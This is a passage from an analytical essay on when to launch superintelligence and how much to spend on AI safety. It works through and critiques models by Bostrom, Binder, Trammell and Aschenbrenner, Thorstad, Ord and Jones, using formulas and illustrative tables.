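where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after the launch. With 10% safety progress, the factor is 1.23, so a 23% improvement is enough. With 1% progress, life would have to be about 3.4 times as good. A planner facing slow progress launches while the risk is still high, so impatience applies to a prize that will probably never arrive.

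An impatient person should want an earlier launch in some cases and a later one in others, depending on how fast the risk is falling. The published tables include a case where the risk starts at 80% and life after the launch is twice as good. As the discount rate rises from 1.5% to 3% and then 5%, the best wait with 10% progress shortens from 12.2 years to 11.1 and 10.1. With 1% progress, it lengthens from 21.9 years to 27.1 and 31.4.

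A better life after the launch justifies launching sooner, but only up to a point. At a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34%. People can enjoy that life only if they survive to reach it, and waiting improves their chances while the risk is high.

The last row of the table adds diminishing returns to lifespan. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot, although the average number of years is unchanged. Bostrom represents this reluctance with the utility function

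u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where x is a person's remaining life, discounted and adjusted for quality. The curvature γ is 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value different lengths of life. It delays the launch by 1.1 years in the 20% case, and raising γ to 0.35 delays it by 1.9 years.

A γ of 0.26 reflects mild caution, since someone with that value would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining life. A γ of 1 or more makes immediate death infinitely bad in this formula, so no benefit could justify launching today. The studies support a γ well below 1, but they asked about ordinary lifespans, and people may answer differently when the choice is about the end of the human race.

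### Reach the capability fast, then pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, followed by diminishing returns. He expects the burst because researchers will then be able to test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over.

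In the main version of the model, the risk of catastrophe falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, and then at 25% for a year. The rate drops to 5% or 10% for the next five years and to 2% after that. If AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best wait would be 1.3 years, which would reduce the risk to about 10.5%. The best wait is 0.3 years for an initial risk of 5% and 6.3 years for an initial risk of 80%.

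Each of these waits ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends. The model therefore supports pausing while safety research is going well and launching when it slows, but it provides no evidence that the right wait is 1.3 years, because Bostrom chose the rates and durations to illustrate the pattern.

The best launch date can be much earlier if the planner can also speed up the work before AGI. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk is 20% now, and research cuts it by 5% a year until then. At the normal pace, the best launch date is 3.6 months after AGI arrives, or 10.3 years from now. If the planner can bring AGI forward to today, the best policy is to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch.

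Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It follows from the assumed burst of progress, since ten years at 5% a year cut the risk by 40%, while the first 1.3 years with the real system cut it by 48%. The fast route is still riskier, with a 10.5% risk at launch against about 8.4% on the slow route. The planner accepts these two extra percentage points of extinction risk to get the benefits nine years earlier. A planner minimising the probability of catastrophe would prefer the slow route.

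The plan also fails if the pause never happens. Reaching AGI today and launching it at once would carry the full 20% risk, whereas taking ten years and then launching without a pause would carry 12%. Competitors who rushed to AGI but didn't pause would therefore end up worse off than if they had gone slowly. A company with a long lead could pause without losing its place, but Bostrom wrote that any lead was a few months. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong and says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

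Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing the date in advance. In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner launches early after repeated passes and waits longer after repeated failures.

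In one of Bostrom's scenarios, using tests to decide when to launch, instead of a fixed pause, shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility still rises by about 3%, because people get the benefits sooner when the system looks safe. A planner who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would prefer the fixed pause to that policy, but could still benefit from using the tests to decide when to wait longer.

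People have less reason to hurry if they can live much longer without superintelligence. Suppose AGI is available today with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and mortality before launch falls to the level Bostrom expects after it. The best wait then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%.

A commenter objected that the paper explores this possibility without estimating its likelihood, even though ordinary medical research might achieve it within many living people's lifetimes. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counted as another reason to pause late. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that people may be able to get some of the benefits of superintelligence without the risk of launching it.

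### Priority for the worst off

People now alive would not all choose the same launch date. Applying the timing rule to each person's own chance of dying gives a rough idea of how far they would disagree. With 10% safety progress and no discounting, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want a launch at any catastrophe risk below 48%, while someone with a 1% chance should wait until the risk falls to 8%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the launch is supposed to provide, so on life-years alone they gain nothing from an immediate launch and should wait until ageing begins to raise their chance of dying.

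People who are poor or miserable also do better with an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom combines these observations with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor count for more, the best launch date for the whole population is earlier, because these groups do better with an early launch.

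People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy is lower. The poor therefore also tend to have less time to wait for superintelligence.

It is harder to say whether old people are worse off at all, since they have fewer years ahead of them but have already had more. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken someone's claim to future ones. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. It seems wrong to him to prefer the 10-year-old merely because that child has lived less.

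A stronger argument for waiting is that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. If so, the old have little to gain from a launch, and the young could lose the normal lifespan they would probably have had. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify a much later launch, but thinks people who hold it confuse age with illness and loneliness, which successful AI would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so most of them evidently did not think their lives were already full.

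The priority argument depends on the worst off receiving the treatment. A commenter pointed out that governments might restrict it or the rich might keep it for themselves. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest lived as before, average life expectancy after a launch would be 176 years, which still gives a cutoff of 77%. But the launch would endanger the other nine-tenths without lengthening their lives, so they should accept no risk. If the excluded people are the worst off, giving them priority favours delay.

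### A 97% risk for everyone or death for 97%

Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction in his models could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. Average life expectancy is the same either way, because a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people both leave 3% of the expected life-years after the launch.

One commenter used this equivalence to argue against the model. Almost nobody would accept a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. A 97% chance of extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors of the plan could rebuild and have descendants. The commenter concluded that if the plan is unacceptable, the gamble must be too.

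The equivalence also applies at lower risks. In the 20% case, the rule recommends launching at a risk of 18.6%, which on this measure is equivalent to a launch certain to kill about 1.5 billion people.

Bostrom answered that he never meant the 97% as an acceptable risk. It is the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy in a model that leaves out fairness and diminishing returns to lifespan. He added that killing people differs morally from allowing technology to proceed, and that the massacre would create an extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors.

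These differences are good reasons to think the massacre worse in some respects than the gamble. They also show how much life expectancy leaves out, because the model can't distinguish two outcomes that nearly everyone thinks are different. The commenter's argument is therefore stronger as an objection to choosing a policy by the model alone than as proof that every such gamble is as bad as mass murder.

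Jones's model has the same symmetry because its planner adds up everyone's welfare (Markus Academy 2025, summarizing one of his talks). Such a planner may still count future people, so the symmetry doesn't depend on the person-affecting view.

### What people want besides their own survival

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future people and to Bostrom's decision to publish this analysis before one that includes them. He fears policymakers will take the results literally despite the paper's caveats. He also thinks the model misrepresents the people it does count. He suspects most people would reject as absurd even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000.

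Many people now alive want their grandchildren to have children and humanity to continue, and a person-affecting view could count those wishes. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but only for relatives who already exist. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. He expects these two concerns to roughly cancel, but no similar opposing concern cancels the wish for humanity to survive.

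One commenter proposed a useful test, which is to imagine that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived a long and happy life. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though existing people would lose no life-years. Another commenter doubted that people care much about humanity continuing, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But birth rates are weak evidence, because people can want humanity to continue without wanting more children themselves.

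Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He said it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that working out what each part implies is a normal way to study a hard question. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't settle how much weight the result should have, and a small weight on the future changes the launch date a great deal.

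One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their best attainable life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% progress, they would still expect 1,008 years of life, but the launch would move from eight months away to about 11 years away. None of the original cases then had an immediate launch, and every launch was delayed by at least four years. A 10% sacrifice allows such long delays because expected life-years change slowly around the best date.

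*Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum summary of the paper, lists two main weaknesses in the paper. One is that it leaves out concern for the species. The other is that a failed launch might be worse than death, for instance if it left people under the permanent rule of their enemies. The model assigns failure a value of zero. If failure were on average as bad as success is good, the risk at which to launch would halve, from 18.6% to 9.3%, and the wait in the 20% case would grow to a little over seven years. This is a large change, but it depends on an extreme assumption.

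Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. Haggstrom asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, but not of every person, because that would amount to a ban. In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that a patient can have the final say on an operation and still want someone to analyse the odds. The two positions are compatible, because an estimate of life expectancy can inform a vote on the launch without replacing it.

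### Would the launch ever come?

A commenter raised a different problem: rerunning the model could postpone the launch forever. Suppose the model recommends waiting three years. A year later, people run it again for everyone then alive, whose remaining life expectancy is still about 40 years. It might recommend three years again, and do the same every year after that.

Recalculating later doesn't postpone the launch if the risk keeps falling. The rule is to launch once the risk falls to a set level, which doesn't depend on today's date or the starting risk. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is 18.6%. Starting from a risk of 25%, the best wait is 2.8 years. After one year the risk is 22.5% and the best wait is 1.8 years. Each new calculation gives the same launch date, unless people learn that the risk is higher or progress slower than they thought.

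The commenter's worry also applies, in a different form, if the people in charge are always young and healthy. Bostrom points out that such a group might prefer to wait for decades, and that by then a new group with its own reasons for delay could have replaced them. If only life-years counted, a government made up only of healthy 20-year-olds would never launch, however safe the system became, because its members would always already have the low death rate that the launch is supposed to bring.

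## Does giving weight to future generations always favour delay?

When future generations had full weight, the three-year pause scored better than an immediate launch, but that example assumed that only AI could destroy civilisation. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also destroy it during the pause, and a successful launch would have prevented that, then waiting also puts future generations at risk.

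### Binder's timing rule

Launching a superintelligence carries a one-time transition risk, whereas living with nuclear weapons carries a state risk that adds up for as long as the weapons exist. Gan draws the same distinction within AI development, between the step hazard of each advance and the state hazard of the models already in use.

Binder (2021) weighed the two kinds of risk in what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. The planner's only aim is for humanity to survive until the launch and then through it, which means minimising total existential risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines this as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time.

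Let b be the background hazard, which here means the yearly chance that something other than the launch destroys civilisation. The model assumes that a successful launch removes this hazard for good. As in Bostrom's model, the risk of a launch after t years is p = p₀e^(−kt), where k is the rate of safety progress. The chance that everything goes well is then

W = e^(−bt) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, which adds k × p a year to the chance of success. It also exposes civilisation to other disasters, each of which would destroy a 1 − p chance of success, so it costs b × (1 − p) a year. The gain and the loss are equal when kp = b(1 − p), which gives

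p* = b/(b + k)

The planner should launch as soon as the risk falls to p*, or immediately if it is already lower. The table shows an example with a 20% risk today and 10% safety progress a year, so k is 0.105.

| Yearly background hazard, b | Risk at launch | Best wait | Chance that all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approaches 0 | For ever | Approaches 100% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 years | 99.99% |
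| 0.1% | 0.94% | 29 years | 96.2% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years | 84.4% |
| 3% | 20% | None | 80% |

Maxipok leads to a launch date whenever the background hazard, b, is above zero. If b is zero, the launch never happens, which is the same permanent ban that results from counting only AI catastrophes.

The second row uses an upper estimate of natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, based on the fossil record and the survival of other mammals. Even a hazard that small limits the best wait to less than a century. The third row uses the economist Nicholas Stern's often-quoted figure of 0.1% a year. Nobody has measured the risk from human-made causes, and raising the annual figure from 0.1% to 1% shortens the best wait by 21 years.

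Giving weight to future generations doesn't always favour delay, because slower safety progress can remove the case for waiting. If research cut the launch risk by only 1% a year and b were 1%, p* would be about 50%. A planner who cared only about humanity's long-run survival would then launch today at a 20% risk.

The hazard is a reason to launch sooner only to the extent that a successful launch would remove it. If superintelligence could prevent pandemics but not wars between the states that control it, only the risk from pandemics would count. The hazard may also change during the wait. Bostrom expects that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by raising the stakes of a conflict between great powers. A planner who expects this should launch sooner than one who expects the hazard to stay at today's level.

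The table makes the exact launch date look more important than it is. With b at 0.1%, launching ten years before or after the best date lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point. A planner who waits two or three decades will do about as well as possible, even without knowing b precisely.

### The price of a year

For existing people, the same launch risk and the same rate of safety progress gave a best wait of 8.1 months. The rule behind that figure has almost the same form as Binder's. Writing m₀ and m₁ for a person's yearly chance of dying before and after the launch, it becomes

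p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

An individual's chance of dying replaces civilisation's chance of being destroyed. The term m₁ accounts for the ordinary year the person lives while waiting.

The objectives differ in how much of a successful launch's value a one-year delay would lose if the launch were certain to succeed. The planner waits while the year's gain in safety is worth more than this loss. The next table compares objectives, again with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress. All figures are illustrative.

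| What the planner counts | Price of a year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI causes a catastrophe | 0 | For ever |
| A billion-year future at full weight, with no other hazards | One billionth | 160 years |
| Humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 0.1% | 0.1% | 29 years |
| Humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 1% | 1% | 7.9 years |
| Everyone's welfare, discounted at 3%, with life twice as good after launch | 1.5% | 5.6 years |
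| Life-years of existing people | 2.4% | 8.1 months |

In the second row, each year of delay loses only one of a billion good years. But after 160 years, the remaining launch risk is about one in 100 million, and another year of research would reduce it by too little to make up for the lost year.

In the fifth row, the planner expects the population to stay the same size. Postponing the launch by a year loses 3% of the value of everything after the launch. But people still live an ordinary year while they wait, which is worth half as much as a year after the launch, so the net loss is 1.5%. A lower discount rate would lengthen this wait, although Jones found that a lower rate can raise the acceptable risk when AI makes people live longer and the population grows as a result.

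The choice of objective matters a lot for both groups. With a background hazard of 0.1%, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving if the launch comes after 8.1 months and a 96% chance if it comes after 29 years. But with the constant death rate in Bostrom's model, just over half of the people now alive would die during those 29 years. Existing people's expected life-years would fall from about 1,121 to about 690.

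That constant death rate accounts for part of the gap between 8.1 months and 29 years, because at the actual rate of about 0.8%, existing people would do best to wait about ten years.

An existential disaster would also kill existing people, so the background hazard makes waiting more dangerous for them too. If that hazard, b, were 1% and their ordinary death rate 0.8%, the best delay for them would fall from about ten years to between three and four. With the same hazard, a planner who counts only humanity's survival would wait almost eight years. Ageing gives existing people an extra reason to hurry that future generations don't share.

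### Growing through a dangerous period

Binder's planner faces one gamble and a steady background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider all of technological development, in which each new level of technology may be more or less dangerous than the last. They argue that faster progress often improves humanity's long-run chances of survival, even when it raises the danger in the short run.

In the simplest version, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Moving faster doesn't change the hazard at any level, but it reduces the time spent there. If Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, the cumulative risk is

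X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Doubling the speed at every level halves X. If X were 1, for example, this would raise the chance of survival from 37% to 61%.

If progress stopped, the hazard would stay at its current level for ever and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

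This argument works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, X is infinite, and a temporary burst of progress makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, for the same reason as in Jones's model. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows. Technology raises the hazard through α, and restraint lowers it through β. While people are poor, the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises. Later the planner cuts x, for instance by banning dangerous methods or paying for pandemic detection, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

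Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. The first condition means that people can reduce the hazard by spending all the gains from new technology on safety, without consuming less than before. In the second, γ measures the curvature of utility, which also had a large effect on Jones's results. If γ is 1 or less, the planner never shifts to safety fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the end.

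In the paper's example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving for ever. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the immediate hazard to about 0.12% a year but skip ten years of danger, so the chance of survival would rise overall by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain compared with the risks in the timing models. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. So someone could accept all of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claims about growth and still want to delay superintelligence.

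Their argument also holds only if every kind of technology speeds up together. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology advances. The safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + t) raised to some power. If that power is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving. If faster progress raises the power to 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and humanity is certain to die out. A race to build more capable AI while safety research continues at its old pace looks more like this example than like a general speed-up.

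The result also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing the same things sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one at a time, faster development raises the risk. Good policy can offset this when one safety measure covers many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does, but it helps less when every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

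Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that a permanent halt can lower transition risk, because people then never run the most advanced experiments, but that some growth is still safer than none if there is any state risk. This supports growth in general, but it gives no reason to launch a particular system this year. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the newer version of their paper, quotes this passage but goes too far in concluding that a pause merely lengthens people's exposure to danger.

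The assumption about policy is the hardest to accept. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who balances consumption against safety well, but they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments fall far short of this. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the paper, Shulman objects that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Wealth would then do little to reduce the most serious risks. Aschenbrenner also warned in the original paper that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds much risk and safety research quickly yields diminishing returns.

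### If every century is dangerous

Longtermists often assume that if humanity survives the present danger, it will have a very long future. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this assumption doesn't fit well with the claim that existential risk is high. If the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity probably won't last that long.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

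V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 1%, it is worth 99.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives it, the total value is this century plus the expected future after it, or v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

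f × r × v/r = f × v

Even removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) is worth only as much as one century. The level of risk cancels out because, when it is higher, there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to protect.

For the same reason, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and a whole century when it is 1%. In *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's related paper on the value of reducing existential risk, Harris says the paper's main surprise is that the case for reducing risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

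Thorstad applies the idea to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, this saves a year of life for $18 to $50, assuming that humanity otherwise lasts a million years. If other disasters carry a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the spending protects only the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

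The objection also weakens Bostrom's argument that a percentage point of safety is worth 10 million years of delay. With a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the same percentage point is worth about four and a half years.

But this doesn't mean future generations would want a launch soon. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year. If a launch can't remove that risk, it has the same effect as a discount rate of 0.22%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the best wait starting from a launch risk of 20% would be about 28 years, almost as long as in Binder's model with a background hazard of 0.1%. The shorter future reduces the value of both a safer launch and an earlier one. Thorstad's argument therefore matters more for how existential safety compares with other good causes than for when to launch.

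The usual reply is what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a permanently low level. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the future is worth 10,000 centuries, so removing the 20% risk is worth 2,000 centuries.

The risk has to fall soon as well as by a large amount. If it stayed at 20% for ten centuries before falling, humanity would probably not survive to reach the safe period. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 270 centuries. That is still far more than one century, but it depends on the risk staying extremely low for about a million years.

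Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives one reason to expect such a fall, since rich societies may choose to pay for safety. Many longtermists expect it for another reason. They think an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers. But this answer to Thorstad also gives them a reason not to wait too long. If superintelligence is what would end the dangerous period, each year of delay prolongs that period, and b in Binder's rule is above zero.

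### Moving the whole future a year earlier

Another argument for speed is that progress makes life better, so bringing all of it forward would benefit every later generation. Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that whether this argument holds depends on what eventually ends humanity.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the quality of life as a curve over time and measures the value of the future as the area under it, without discounting later years. The chapter cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left.

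If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the day the sun makes Earth uninhabitable, advancing progress by a year means people skip one year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, higher quality. But if the end comes from something humanity will invent, advancing progress also brings that invention forward, and people live through the same future minus a year at today's quality.

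For example, suppose a year today is worth 1 and a year at the end is worth 10. Advancing progress by a year gains 9 if the date of the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end comes a year earlier too. The expected gain and loss balance if there is a 10% chance that the date is fixed. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress, since the final years could be far better than today's. But he thinks people know too little about how humanity will end to say whether advancing all progress is good or bad.

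Economists can avoid the problem by discounting later years, because the loss at the end then hardly counts. Ord finds that troubling, since this defence of progress depends on giving little weight to the people who bear the loss.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, reaching each level of technology a year earlier removes a year of danger as well as a year of ordinary life, so humanity can expect to last longer. Ord is open to this kind of argument for speed but doubts that protection from natural disasters could support it. He puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century and notes that progress seems to have added larger risks. The case for speed therefore depends mostly on whether new technology will reduce the dangers that earlier technology created.

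Most proposals to pause AI would hold back more capable systems while safety research continued, which is an example of what Ord calls differential progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of this could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close. Under Binder's rule, if a pause also stopped safety work, k would be zero and p* would be 100%. As long as there was any background hazard, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would then do better to launch at once than to wait, however dangerous the launch.

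## How much should be spent on AI safety under each objective?

A government that wants a safer launch can also pay for more safety research while AI development continues. This costs everyone some money but doesn't delay the benefits of AI.

Spending on safety lowers value given survival much less than pausing does. Suppose people give up 1% of their consumption every year for ten years, or a tenth of one year's consumption in total. Jones values the average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, so the programme lowers value given survival by only about 0.06%, compared with about 7% for people now alive under the three-year pause. The two objectives would therefore disagree about the programme only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe very little.

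The two objectives also tend to favor the same projects when the budget is fixed. If the budget is $1 billion, every option costs the same, so under either objective the best project is usually the one that lowers the probability of catastrophe most.

Safety work can still slow AI down, depending on where its resources come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take extra computing power for safety from either its customers or its research on new capabilities. New capabilities arrive on the same dates if the computing power comes from customers but later if it comes from capability research, so safety spending of the second kind is partly a pause.

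### Where each objective stops

A planner who minimises the probability of catastrophe should keep spending on safety as long as another dollar lowers that probability at all, while one who maximises expected value should stop when the last dollar brings only a dollar of expected benefit.

Let D be the expected loss that spending could prevent, in money. Suppose that spending x reduces this loss to De^(−ax), where a measures how effective the spending is. The next dollar then prevents a loss of aDe^(−ax). Setting that equal to one dollar gives the best budget:

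x* = ln(aD)/a

A planner who maximises expected value spends nothing on safety if aD is below 1, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. If the expected loss is $100 billion with no spending, and each $20 billion spent halves what remains, this planner's best budget is about $36 billion, which leaves an expected loss of about $29 billion. Another $20 billion would prevent only about $14 billion of that loss, but a planner who minimises the probability of catastrophe would spend it anyway.

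In this formula, the best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved in 2002 that the same limit holds for information security spending under broad assumptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI agents.

A modeller can also cap a catastrophe-minimising planner's spending by giving it a fixed budget. In Gan's model, a regulator minimises the hazard of catastrophe, subject to a budget for the services that customers lose and a deadline for each new capability. At the baseline budget, moving computing power from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The regulator would accept a larger budget if offered one, so the model can't show whether the budget is the right size.

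### What people pay for a small cut in risk

A planner who maximizes expected value has to put a price on survival to decide when to stop spending on AI safety. Economists usually start from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they pay $10 million and can expect to save one life. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

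US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, it is roughly 5–10% of income a year. This is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk, so a programme that removes only part of it is worth proportionally less.

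The calculation extrapolates from small risks to much larger ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk.

Jones supports the estimate with a comparison to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model he wrote with two other economists, people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a 0.44% mortality rate.

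### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones's planner spends a share s of GDP on safety every year for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period there is a single chance, δ, that AI kills everyone. The planner cares only about people now alive, who enjoy the rest of their lives if they survive. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries values he considers low: η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180. Their product is 1.8%, so the planner would spend nearly 1.8% of GDP.

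In the full model, η changes with spending. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The curvature of utility is 2, and the discount rate is about 1%. Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million because people will be ten years older when the danger comes. The table shows the results when he changes one assumption at a time.

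| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
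| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds a future population the size of today's. Each future person would lose a whole life in a catastrophe, so counting them nearly doubles the best share to spend on AI safety.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation as well raised the average to 18.4%.

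### Ten years of costs

The spending shares in the March 2025 working paper are larger than its own value of life justifies. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. After Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, a life is worth about 122 years of consumption, so the cut in risk is worth about 0.41 years, and the planner pays almost four times that.

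The discrepancy comes from the units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but compares it with the cost of one year of spending, even though the spending lasts ten. Counting all ten years makes the benefit per dollar a tenth as large. In the baseline, the first dollar then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best share to spend is zero.

The next table recalculates the best share with the full cost. It keeps Jones's other baseline assumptions and is only an illustration.

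| Who counts | Starting risk 1% | Starting risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 0% | 15.8% |
| One future generation as well | 4.9% | 29.5% |
| Ten future generations | 27% | 49% |
| A thousand | 68% | 83% |
| A million | 97% | 99% |
| Only whether AI causes a catastrophe | 100% | 100% |

Jones's published shares are therefore about right for a risk of 10%, ten times the risk he assumed. That figure is not outlandish, since AI researchers in the survey he cites gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the planner who counts only people now alive would spend 8.3% of GDP. But the claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP doesn't hold for the risks of 0–2% in his main simulation. By a rough estimate, only 15% of those runs would justify any spending.

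The zero in the first row also depends on a pessimistic assumption about research. If removing half of the removable risk takes a whole year's GDP, the first $28 billion, about 0.1% of US GDP, removes less than a thousandth of it. Early spending in a small field probably removes more than that. Jones's simpler calculation, with η fixed at 0.01, allows for this because each doubling of spending lowers the risk by the same proportion. Counting all ten years reduces its result from 1.8% to about 0.18% of GDP a year, or $50 billion in the United States.

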